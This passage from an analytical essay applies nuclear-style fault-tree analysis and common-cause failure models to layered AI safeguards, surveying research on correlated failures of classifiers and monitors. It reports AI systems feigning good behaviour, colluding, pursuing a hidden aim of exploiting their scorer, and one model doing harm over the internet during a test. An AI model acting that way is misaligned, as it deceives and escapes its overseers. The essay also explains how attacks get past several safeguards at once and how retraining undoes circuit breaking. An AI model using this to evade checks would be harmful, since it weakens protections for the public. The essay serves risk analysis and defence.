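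The Nuclear Energy Institute, the US nuclear industry's trade association, sets cut-offs for both scores in its *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* (2005). Plants use these cut-offs to sort their equipment by importance. A component is a candidate for the important group if its Fussell-Vesely importance is above 0.005 or its RAW is above 2. It is also a candidate if the RAW is above 20 for an event in which it and other components fail for one shared reason.

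The guideline's worked example is a valve with six entries in the tree, such as failing to open or standing closed during maintenance. No single entry has a Fussell-Vesely importance above 0.005, but together they come to 0.0108, so the valve passes. Its highest RAW as a single valve is only 1.7, but the event in which it and two similar valves all fail to open has a RAW of 54, so the valve also passes on RAW. An analyst who looked only at single failures of single valves would have missed it on both measures.

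These cut-offs would not help the imaginary service much. A limit of 0.005 makes sense for a plant with many components, most of which account for a tiny share of the risk. The service has six measures and two paths, so every measure exceeds 0.005, and so does the useless declaration. The RAW limit of 2 does divide the list, with vetting and the outbound data limit below it, but both of these still reduce the risk. Losing the vetting would add 0.012 disasters a year, nearly as much as the service's whole present risk.

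Fussell-Vesely importance becomes more useful when the analyst separates the causes of a measure's failure. The classifier can fail because it misjudges a request or because it is not running. Suppose these have chances of 0.015 and 0.005, which an OR gate combines into about 0.02. The misuse cut set then splits into two, which contribute 0.009 and 0.003 disasters a year. Misjudged requests account for 69% of the total risk and outages for 23%. If an alarm for outages costs much less than a better classifier, it may be the better purchase.

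Outages can also go unnoticed, as Anthropic's did. If the imaginary classifier were off for one attempt in ten, the service's yearly risk would rise to 0.069, but the classifier's RAW would fall from 46 to about 9, because removing a classifier that is already off some of the time adds less risk. A manager who saw only the lower RAW might cut the classifier's budget, when the right response is to switch it back on.

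### Removing several measures at once

Suppose the service considers dropping vetting, refusal training and account monitoring to save money, keeping the classifier as its one strong defence against misuse. An analyst tests the removals one at a time and finds that they would add 0.012, 0.028 and 0.018 disasters a year. Adding these to the present risk gives an estimated total of 0.071, about five and a half times today's.

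The true total is 10 × 0.02 + 0.001 = 0.201 disasters a year, which is 15.5 times today's total. Dropping the monitoring adds 0.018 disasters a year if vetting and refusal training remain, but 0.12 if they have already been dropped.

The theft measures look even more expendable individually, with RAWs of 2.5 and 1.7. If both are removed, every theft attempt succeeds and the yearly risk is 0.212, 16 times today's. RAW scores of single measures therefore cannot justify removing a group. The analyst has to rerun the tree with the whole group switched off. Six measures form only 63 possible groups, so a computer can try them all.

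All these calculations are also based on a constant number of attempts, but real attackers would change how often they try. If they learned that the classifier had been removed and doubled their attempts, the removal would multiply the risk by 92 instead of 46.

### Attempts to model AI risk in this way

Few people have tried to apply such methods to advanced AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers manage risk, describes the use of established hazard-analysis techniques as still comparatively limited. The existing attempts differ mainly in how they handle missing data.

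*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses broad probability bands instead of exact probabilities. Assessors use its workbook to consider how an AI system's abilities, knowledge and access to tools could each lead to harm. They trace the causes forwards with event trees and backwards with fault trees. For a simple scenario, they might multiply three probabilities: the chance that the ability exists, the chance that somebody misuses it if it does, and the chance that the misuse leads to harm.

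The evidence for each factor can come from system tests, monitoring, theory, expert judgement or red-team exercises, in which people attack a system to test its defences. Assessors then choose a likelihood band. The highest band runs from one in ten to certainty, the next from one in a hundred to one in ten, and most of the others also span a factor of ten. If team members still disagree after discussing their reasons, they use the highest estimate to avoid understating the risk.

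Bands this wide reflect how little anyone knows, but they are too coarse to show the effect of most single measures. The imaginary service's risk of 0.013 falls in the band from one in a hundred to one in ten. Losing any one of vetting, refusal training, monitoring, access control or the outbound data limit would raise the risk to between 0.022 and 0.041, which is in the same band. Only losing the sixth measure, the classifier, would move the service into a higher band. A developer who relied on the band alone could conclude that the other five do nothing.

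SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has developed a method that produces more detailed figures. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates harm by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. It breaks the chance of success into steps using a process "akin to Fault Tree Analysis", with AND and OR gates like those above.

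The first estimate is for attackers without AI and draws on incident reports and historical frequencies. Experts then consider a hypothetical AI model that can solve a given task in a standard test, and everything easier, but usually nothing harder. They estimate how much access to this model would change each step, giving a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. A computer draws values from these ranges many times and calculates the total each time, which produces a spread of possible totals.

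One scenario can take up to a month of part-time work by people who understand both AI and the field in question. In one small check of whether its reviewers were paying attention, the team gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, three of which it had falsified along with their justifications. The expert objected to all three. This suggests that a good reviewer will notice a badly wrong figure, but it does not show that the remaining figures were right.

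The results are in a companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which models nine kinds of cyberattack. In one, criminal groups extort money from small and medium-sized businesses by locking their files. The estimated damage without AI is about $102 million a year (10 groups × 200 attempts each × a 6.4% chance of success × $0.8 million per successful attack).

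With the AI models of October 2025, the middle 90% of estimates for the same scenario ran from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion a year, a roughly 200-fold difference. The chance of success alone ranged from 0.4% to 15%, and the number of groups from about 4 to 58. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and present them as a starting point for other experts to criticise.

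Multiplying uncertain numbers usually produces such wide ranges. In the imaginary service, suppose the number of misuse attempts and the four failure chances could each be half or double the stated value. If all five were wrong in the same direction, the misuse risk would be 32 times too high or too low. Errors will often partly cancel, but a mistake that affects all the inputs, such as underestimating how skilled the attackers are, would not.

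For eight of the nine SaferAI scenarios, the researchers asked language models to play the part of experts in estimating the effect of AI. Nine human experts made the estimates for the remaining scenario, extortion. Where the researchers could compare the two groups, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, which may only mean that they were too alike. The humans were not always reliable either. One gave a figure three times lower than the starting value they were supposed to adjust, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

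These models also don't give a RAW for any of an AI developer's safeguards. They describe how much AI helps an attacker and leave out the new defences people might put up in response. A developer could use the same method to compare its own measures, but would have to add them to the tree and find each one's probability of failure.

### Whether the ranking survives when the total is wrong

A fault tree includes only the failures that somebody thought of. Engineers can list the ways a pump or valve fails, and by 2005 US nuclear plants had accumulated more than 2,700 reactor-years of operation from which to count how often each happens. A large AI model does not divide into parts with known failure rates, and it may fail in ways its makers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

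Analysts can add a term to an OR gate for routes they have not listed. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this is normal practice, but set the term to zero to keep their first version simple. Participants in a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues thought that many current methods may in effect give only a lower bound on the risk, because they cover just some of the ways things could go wrong.

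Jackson and colleagues reply that such a model can still be good enough for comparing measures. Two models might give very different figures for the yearly damage yet rank the measures' benefits in the same order. They regard this agreement as a good sign, and think a lower bound may be adequate for deciding which measures to put first. Setting a legal limit on risk may instead require cautious assumptions and an upper bound.

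We can test this reply on the imaginary service. Suppose that every figure is right except the number of theft attempts, which is actually 2 a year, not the estimated 0.2. Companies do not detect every attempt to steal from them, so an error of this size is quite possible.

| Measure | RAW with 0.2 theft attempts a year | RAW with 2 theft attempts a year |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 46 | 28 |
| Refusal training | 3.2 | 2.3 |
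| Access control | 2.5 | 9.6 |
| Account monitoring | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Vetting | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Outbound data limit | 1.7 | 5.1 |

The total risk rises only from 0.013 to 0.022, but access control moves from third place to second, and the outbound data limit moves from last to third. Much smaller errors also change the ranking. Access control overtakes refusal training at 0.3 theft attempts a year and falls behind the monitoring at 0.18. Nobody could estimate the rate of theft attempts precisely enough to rule out such errors.

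The reply works much better for measures on the same path. If there are a hundred misuse attempts a year instead of ten, the total risk is nine times higher, but the four misuse measures stay in the same order because the number of attempts multiplies the effect of all four equally. Their order depends only on how often each one fails. The classifier would still rank first even if its true failure chance were 14 times the estimate. Refusal training and monitoring fail 30% and 40% of the time, so one more round of tests could easily change their order.

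A developer can therefore have some confidence in a ranking of measures within one path if their failure chances are far apart. To compare a measure that guards against misuse with one that guards against theft, the developer needs to know how common each kind of attack is, and those figures are often the least certain in the tree.

A cautious estimate for one path can also hide the importance of measures on another. With a hundred misuse attempts a year, the RAW of access control falls to 1.2 and that of the outbound data limit to 1.1, although both protect the weights as well as before. An analyst who chose a high figure for misuse to be on the safe side would make the protections against theft look dispensable. Taking the highest estimate after a disagreement can have this effect.

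When a pessimistic estimate of flooding dominates a plant's total, a Nuclear Energy Institute guideline has analysts calculate the scores twice, with and without the dominant contributor. A component whose score exceeds a cut-off in either calculation is a candidate for the important group. In the theft path alone, access control has a RAW of 20 and the outbound data limit a RAW of 10. The guideline also requires further tests before anyone treats a component with low scores as unimportant. For instance, analysts raise all the estimates of human error to the top of their plausible range, then lower them to the bottom, and see whether the component's scores rise above the cut-offs.

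In two of the nine SaferAI scenarios, the models indicated, perhaps wrongly, that the AI of the time reduced the expected harm. Murray and colleagues think this was partly because the simulated experts expected unreliable AI tools to hinder attackers. But the simulated experts also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates, without the long tail of very high values, and this lowered the average. The way an estimator expresses uncertainty can therefore affect even the direction of a comparison.

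Changing the known inputs does not show the effect of a path missing from the tree. Suppose an unlisted danger adds another 0.013 disasters a year and none of the six measures affects it. The ranking stays the same because the addition is equal for every measure. But the RAW of access control drops from 2.5 to 1.7, and the RAW of account monitoring drops from 2.4 to 1.7, so both fall below the nuclear cut-off of 2. Jackson and colleagues' reply holds for the ranking here, but a developer using a fixed cut-off would reach different decisions.

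The ranking itself changes if one of the measures also protects against the unlisted danger. Suppose that about once in twenty years a staff member tries to misuse an internal version of the model that has no refusal training or classifier, and only account monitoring could catch it. This path adds 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 disasters a year, more than the other two paths together, and moves monitoring from fourth place to second.

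In that case, the monitoring at least had a place in the original tree. If its only purpose had been to catch staff, it would not have appeared there, and removing it would have left the calculated risk at 0.013. Its RAW would have been 1, the same as the annual declaration's. Before dropping a measure with a score like that, a developer should check the list of threats to make sure the tree includes the one the measure was meant to stop.

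## When several measures fail for the same reason

The fault tree for the imaginary AI service assumes that its measures fail independently. When several measures fail for one shared reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Such failures do the most harm in systems that rely on backups, because whatever disables the first measure may disable the backup too. The nuclear industry has led the work on this problem. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of teaching slides by Rausand and Lundteigen, traces the first guideline for modelling these failures to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

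Some shared causes are easy to name, such as one wrong setting that switches off both the classifier and the account monitoring. An analyst can add that setting to the tree as a separate failure. Suppose the setting is wrong for one attempt in a hundred. Only vetting and refusal training can then stop those attempts, and the service's total risk more than doubles, from 0.013 to about 0.028 disasters a year.

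Other shared causes lie in the attacks. Refusal training fails on 30% of attempts and the classifier on 2%, but these are averages. Suppose that one attacker in five is skilled and beats refusal training 70% of the time and the classifier 6% of the time. The others manage 20% and 1%. The averages are still 30% and 2%, and within each group the two measures fail independently. Multiplying the averages suggests that both fail on 0.6% of attempts. The true figure is

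(0.2 × 0.7 × 0.06) + (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.01) = 1%.

This can happen even if the two measures share no defect, as long as the same people are hard for both to stop.

### The beta factor

The simplest engineering model of common-cause failure deals with twin components. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a component's failures that it shares with its twin. If each fails with chance *p*, the chance that both fail is

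β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)².

The first term covers shared failures and the second covers coincidences. Suppose the service adds a second classifier that also misses 2% of attempts. If the two failed independently, 0.04% of attempts would get past both. With a β of 10%, about 0.23% get past both, nearly six times as many. A third classifier would only bring this down to 0.2%, because in this model a shared cause defeats every classifier.

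Refusal training and the classifier fail at different rates, so the failures they share make up a different fraction of each one's total. If they fail together on 1% of attempts, that is half of the classifier's failures but only a thirtieth of refusal training's. It is easier to use the rate at which refusal training fails when the classifier has already failed. This rate is 30% if they are independent, 50% in the example with skilled attackers, and 100% if every attack that beats the classifier also beats refusal training. The table shows how this rate affects the total risk and each measure's RAW, the factor by which the risk would grow without that measure.

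| | Both fail on 0.6% of attempts (independent) | Both fail on 1% | Both fail on 2% (whenever the classifier does) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disasters a year | 0.013 | 0.021 | 0.041 |
| RAW of the classifier | 46 | 29 | 15 |
| RAW of refusal training | 3.2 | 1.95 | 1 |
| RAW of account monitoring | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| RAW of vetting | 1.9 | 1.95 | 2.0 |

In the last column, refusal training still stops 70% of attempts, but removing it would not change the risk, because the classifier would stop all of those attempts. Vetting stops only half of the attackers, but removing it would double the risk.

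Assuming complete dependence is probably too pessimistic here. In the earlier breakdown, a quarter of the classifier's failures were outages, and an outage does not make the model more likely to help an attacker. If refusal training fails on every attack the classifier misclassifies, but on only 30% of those that arrive during an outage, the total risk is 0.034 and the RAW of refusal training is 1.2.

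The usual statistical measure of dependence can make the problem look negligible. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the chance that two safeguards with failure chances *p*₁ and *p*₂ both fail as

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. A joint failure rate of 1% corresponds to a ρ of only 0.06, which many analysts would round to nothing, but it raises the service's risk by about 60%. Even complete dependence gives a ρ of just 0.22, because one measure fails so much more often than the other.

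### Weaknesses that alignment techniques share

Developers also combine several ways of making a model's own behaviour safe. Leonard Dung and Florian Mai, in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that ten techniques which each fail one time in ten would all fail together once in ten billion times if they were independent, but one time in ten if they shared every weakness. To see which is closer to the truth, they compared seven real or proposed techniques:

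- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer.
- **AI feedback:** another model does the rating, following written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will outgrow the supervisor's mistakes.
- **Debate:** two AI systems argue opposite sides, a person picks the winner, and training rewards it.
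- **Representation engineering:** researchers find patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthen or suppress them.
- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and developers use the combined result to train a stronger system.

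They checked each technique against seven failure modes, which are conditions that give it a non-negligible chance of failing to keep a system safe.

| Failure mode | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will not or cannot bear the cost of safety | Scientist AI, amplification | Debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
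| Models learn early on to feign good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave widely | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
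| Good behaviour in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |

Dung and Mai filled in each cell by reasoning about what the technique depends on. Human feedback is safe from collusion because it involves no second AI system, but under AI feedback the model being trained could cooperate with the model that rates it. Debate is vulnerable to extreme capabilities because a human judge may be unable to follow the arguments, just as a gorilla could not judge a debate between humans. Weak-to-strong training is vulnerable to sudden jumps in capability because the current model may be too weak to supervise the next one.

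A model could defeat representation engineering by feigning good behaviour, because researchers apply the technique after the model has acquired its abilities, when it might already be able to mislead them. Debate avoids this problem because mathematical results show that honest debaters can win under idealised assumptions. Scientist AI avoids it because a system without goals arguably has no reason to deceive anyone.

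The most widely shared weakness is dangerous generalisation from training, which threatens six of the seven techniques. Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training overlap most, sharing five failure modes. They are also the cheapest and fit easily into companies' existing training methods. Scientist AI and amplification avoid most of those five failure modes but cost far more. Debate and representation engineering complement each other well, since dangerous generalisation is the only failure mode they share, but nobody knows whether developers can combine them in practice.

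Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and they call it highly exploratory. Some entries in their table rest on analogy. The original experiments on narrow training that spreads into wide misbehaviour mainly used OpenAI's models, and the public does not know whether OpenAI had trained those with AI feedback. Dung and Mai judged AI feedback vulnerable to this failure because it resembles human feedback, so they assumed part of the overlap they report. They also treat amplification inconsistently. Their table marks it as not prone to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both, which would raise its failure modes from two to four.

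A shared failure mode also shows only that two techniques could fail together, not how often they would, so nobody can derive a beta factor from the table.

### What measurements have found

Later experiments provide some numbers for checks placed around a model, but not for training techniques. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) studied checks on AI agents, which act by operating software tools. The test included 560 actions that a check should block. Four AI judges and a set of 174 fixed rules, which look for patterns in an action's text, each gave a verdict on every one.

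Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their misses were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did, about half of what each judge missed. The rules alone missed 13.4%. The rules and one of those judges both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. For the two judges, this is ln 0.052 ÷ ln 0.105, or 1.3 layers. The rules and one judge together are equivalent to about two. Taking the second judge from a different company made little difference.

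The judges' misses overlap partly because some actions are hard for any judge, like the skilled attackers in the example. Yang estimates that this explains 32% to 62% of the overlap, depending on how one measures difficulty and counts misses. The near-independence of the rules is also less certain than it looks, because nobody in the experiment was trying to beat them, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none. On another team's dataset, where every check missed most of the cases, the rules and judges were only about halfway from complete dependence to independence. Yang concludes that the tests detected no dependence, which is weaker than showing that there is none.

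Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around language models, separately and then together. In every comparison precise enough to show a difference, more got through the combined safeguards than estimated from the separate results. The problem may also grow as models improve. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research on many pairs of models whose errors became more correlated as the models became more capable.

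### A weak measure against a strong duplicate

Suppose the imaginary service has the budget for one more measure against misuse. It could add a second classifier that stops 98% of attempts but shares 90% of its failures with the first. Or it could have staff phone customers who place unusual orders, which stops only half of the attackers but fails independently of the other measures. The second classifier would lower the total risk from 0.013 to 0.012, while the phone calls would lower it to 0.007.

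A duplicate lets through roughly a fraction β of what the original misses, while an independent measure lets through a fraction equal to its own miss rate. A weaker but independent measure is therefore the better addition whenever its miss rate is below β. If β were 10%, the duplicate would be much better, since it would let through about 12% of what the first classifier misses and the phone calls would let through 50%. If β were about one half, roughly the overlap between Yang's two judges, the two options would be nearly equal.

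Yang found a similar pattern when adding checks to panels of three judges. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of the dangerous actions when used alone, but across the four possible panels it caught nine that the judges had let through, or two if referring an action to a human counts as stopping it. An extension to the main rules looked much more useful because it cut the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But the panels with the main rules already caught every additional action that the extension caught.

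In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) combined a small classifier with a probe, a simple detector that reads the protected model's internal activity and adds almost no computation. On a collection of past attacks, this pair let fewer through than a pair of classifiers did, while using less computation. The probe's scores were less correlated with the small classifier's than the second classifier's were, although all three had learned from the same kind of data. But the probe was also effective alone, doing almost as well as the small classifier.

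Measures need to be good individually as well as different from each other. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) tested 24 AI monitors and found that the apparent diversity among weak ones was largely noise, and that no panel chosen for low correlation beat the best single monitor. Jha averaged the monitors' scores, so a poor monitor could offset a good one. In the imaginary service, any measure can block an attack by itself, so a poor one cannot stop a good one from working. But it can still block legitimate users. A measure that blocked people at random would fail independently of all the others and still inconvenience everyone.

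### Deciding before anyone has measured the overlap

A developer may have no reliable estimate of how often its safety measures fail together until a real attack exposes the problem. Joint failures are rare, and tests have to produce enough of them to estimate a rate. By the usual statistical standards, it would take about 45 attacks that get past a classifier to tell whether refusal training fails on 30% or 50% of them. If the classifier misses 2% of attacks, collecting those 45 takes about 2,250 simulated attacks, which is feasible. If it misses one in 10,000, collecting them takes about 450,000.

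Alotaibi and Ahmed ran into this limit: their method works for weak safeguards but becomes uninformative as they get stronger. They also found that the results changed with the kind of attack and the model being protected. Real attackers look for weaknesses that several safeguards share, so a figure measured against a less determined attacker probably overstates how independent the safeguards are.

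Testing measures in pairs doesn't show how often larger groups will fail together. For example, three measures might each fail half the time, with every pair failing together a quarter of the time, as they would if their failures were independent. All three could still fail together anywhere from never to a quarter of the time. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that every model tested got the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems wrong, about 2.5 times the share that a standard calculation from pairwise correlations predicted.

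A developer can work out limits without the exact figure, which, as the objection says, is often out of reach. Two measures cannot fail together more often than the more reliable one fails alone. Unless refusal training is especially good at catching what the classifier misses, the service's risk therefore lies between 0.013 and 0.041. If vetting and monitoring might also share that weakness, the upper limit is 0.201, the same as if the classifier were the only defence against misuse.

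The developer can also look for shared causes before they do any damage. Analysts at the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, raise the assumed chance of a joint failure when an inspection finds a deficiency in one component that could also have affected identical ones. Similarly, when someone finds a wording that gets past an AI company's classifier, the company could assume that it also gets past refusal training until a test shows otherwise.

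Analysts can also assume too much dependence. The NRC, which has decades of plant records, has warned that uncertainty can still lead analysts to overestimate common-cause failure and so distort decisions. In the imaginary service, an analyst who assumed complete dependence as a precaution would give refusal training a RAW of 1, and a manager might then remove it.

The cautious assumption therefore depends on the decision. The risk without refusal training is 0.041 in every column of the earlier table, so removing refusal training adds 0.028 if the measures are independent and nothing if they are completely dependent. The developer should assume dependence when stating how safe the service is, giving a risk of up to 0.041, but assume independence when deciding whether to drop refusal training, expecting to add up to 0.028. Dropping it becomes reasonable only if tests show that nearly everything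 that gets past the classifier also gets past refusal training, and if something else protects the service when the classifier is down.

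## Switching measures off in test settings

To find out whether the attacks that beat the classifier also beat refusal training, a developer has to run them with one of the two removed, which engineers call ablation. Developers can't do this on the live service, but they can do it on a copy that only simulated attackers can reach. The copy must be sealed off because a model without safeguards can itself do harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a UK government test in which such a model did harm over the internet.

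The developer first needs a stand-in for disaster that is common enough to count, such as the number of simulated attacks that end with a usable answer, or the model's score on an exam about dangerous biology. The developer then runs the same attacks with all measures on, each one off in turn, each one on alone, each pair on, and none on. With four measures, that makes 16 settings, which is every possible combination.

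### Why removing and adding give different answers

Here is the result for two of the imaginary service's measures, given as the number of attacks out of 1,000 that get through. The figures match the earlier case in which both measures fail on 1% of attempts.

| | Refusal training off | Refusal training on |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier off** | 1,000 | 300 |
| **Classifier on** | 20 | 10 |

Adding refusal training to an unprotected model stops 700 attacks, but removing it from the full system lets through only 10 more. A manager who wants to drop refusal training today needs the figure of 10. To find out what would protect the service during a classifier outage, the manager needs the figure of 700 instead.

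Some of this gap would appear even if the measures were independent, because the classifier leaves few attacks for refusal training to stop. If they were independent, 6 attacks would get through the full system instead of 10. With complete overlap, both numbers in the bottom row would be 20. Refusal training would then seem useless to a developer who only removed measures from the full system, but highly effective to one who only added measures to an unprotected system.

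Other pairs of measures produce the opposite error. Suppose the developer rehearses 100 thefts to test the limit on outbound data. If the limit is on but nobody is watching, the thief takes longer but still gets everything. If staff are watching but there is no limit, the thief finishes copying before anyone opens the alert. All 100 thefts succeed in both cases, but only 10 succeed when both measures are on. Each measure therefore looks worthless when tested alone. When both are on and the developer switches one off, that measure seems to prevent 90 thefts, but these are the same 90 whichever measure is switched off.

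The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers test their safeguards both individually and together. Testing them individually locates a weak component sooner, while testing them together can expose faults that arise only when components that work on their own interact.

Using the same attacks in every setting also helps. If the developer drew a fresh thousand each time, a gap as large as 20 against 10 would occur by luck about one time in 15. If the attacks are the same and ten of them have a different outcome, all changing in the same direction, that would occur by luck about one time in 500.

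### Whether there is any danger to guard against

Switching the classifier off in a test shows how many dangerous answers it blocks, but not whether those answers would have helped anyone cause harm. If they would not have, the classifier prevents no harm, however many answers it blocks.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. The participants attempted five tasks that together model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The staff who judged the results did not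 know which group each participant was in.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three. The ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

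Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting far more people to succeed, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to reliably detect a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, by the formula used earlier for the account monitoring.

Partial progress gave a more sensitive measure. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the others reached the step. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after low completion rates weakened the planned one, so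 it deserves less weight.

The models ran without their safety classifiers (though presumably with their refusal training), so the classifiers can't explain the weak result. But no group used the models with classifiers on, so the trial didn't measure how well the classifiers work. It instead tested an assumption in the imaginary service's fault tree, which counts every misuse attempt that gets past all four measures as a disaster. If the model's help made no difference to anyone's chance of success, the four measures would prevent no disasters.

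Developers had to decide before they had such evidence. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, from a series that the novices used, it turned on stronger protections as a precaution. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic as saying it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction. A trial whose interval extends to 2.6 does not exclude that possibility either.

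The trial is even weaker evidence about models released since then. Two new ones came out during it, and Hong and colleagues published six months after it ended. They warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, partly because newer tools make fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences, a task on which AI gave their participants poor help. Users will change as well. The novices had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never showed a model a picture of their work.

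Some evidence of the change comes from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Teams used the model to write plans for biological scenarios, and graders estimated that reproducing the plans without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and an estimate of time saved is much weaker evidence than a comparison group. The results still suggest a larger effect than novices got in 2025, at least for written plans. A developer who dropped its biology classifier because of Hong's trial would be relying on a test of models it no longer sells.

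### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Some measures are part of how a company trains a model, so removing them means training another model. O'Brien and colleagues did this with data filtering, which removes text about dangerous topics from the training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. The filter used a list of suspect terms to flag documents. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of all documents in the main phase of training. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final phase and restored some.

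The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, which is applied after the main training and teaches a model to scramble its internal activity when it processes text on a dangerous topic. Then they combined the two and attacked each version, using exam questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself.

| What the attacker does | Filtering alone | Circuit breaking alone | Both |
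|---|---|---|---|
| Puts sample questions and answers in the prompt | Resists partly | Resists better | Resists well |
| Trains the model further on the forbidden topic | Resists for up to 10,000 steps | Fails far sooner | Resists |
| Puts a text with the answer in the prompt | Fails | Resists | Resists |
| Trains it further and also supplies the text | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The value of filtering depends on the kind of attack. Against an attacker who supplies the text, filtering adds nothing, whether alone or on top of circuit breaking. Against an attacker who can retrain the model, it provides nearly all the protection. Retraining on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, even with no harmful intent. A developer who tested only with supplied texts would have concluded that filtering was useless.

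For the imaginary service, filtering would therefore matter most on the theft path, because a thief with the weights, unlike a customer, can retrain the model. If filtering left half of the thieves with a model that lacked the knowledge to help them, the theft risk would fall from 0.001 to 0.0005 disasters a year. Testing only the live service would not reveal this benefit.

O'Brien and colleagues admit that ten thousand steps is not much retraining, and anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run many more. They expect the shortage of good training material to be the real obstacle, since the exam and related document collection they used reportedly cost over $200,000 to make. Nobody has measured how much that cost would deter a determined group.

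O'Brien and colleagues also tried a third measure, which failed. They reasoned that if keeping dangerous knowledge from a model makes it safer, teaching it falsehoods about the topic should make it safer still. Anthropic researchers had earlier made a small version of this idea work. So they had another model rewrite the dangerous documents with errors and added these to the training data. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and the filtered models' scores on the dangerous topic often went up. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the fake documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. Without the test, a company might have adopted this measure because it sounded sensible.

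Guessing could also make the stand-in misleading. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing scores 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. A model that lacks the knowledge could therefore score well above chance, and the filter would seem to have failed. O'Brien and colleagues discarded every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a version that never shows the model the choices side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

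### Auditing with and without access

Companies also rely on audits, in which people or AI systems search a model for hidden faults before release. In an ablation of an audit, researchers take away something the auditors use, such as a tool or a source of information, and count how many faults the auditors still find. This requires a model with a fault that somebody already knows about.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such an experiment, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, which was to exploit errors in the automated system that scores its answers. Then they asked four teams, who did not know the aim, to investigate. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, as a customer would, and did not find it.

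This result is encouraging for audits with full access, but it is weak evidence of how much the access contributed. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail anyway, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the team without access. The comparison also cannot show whether the weights or the data mattered more, because the successful teams had both. To separate their effects, the researchers would have needed teams with only the weights and teams with only the data.

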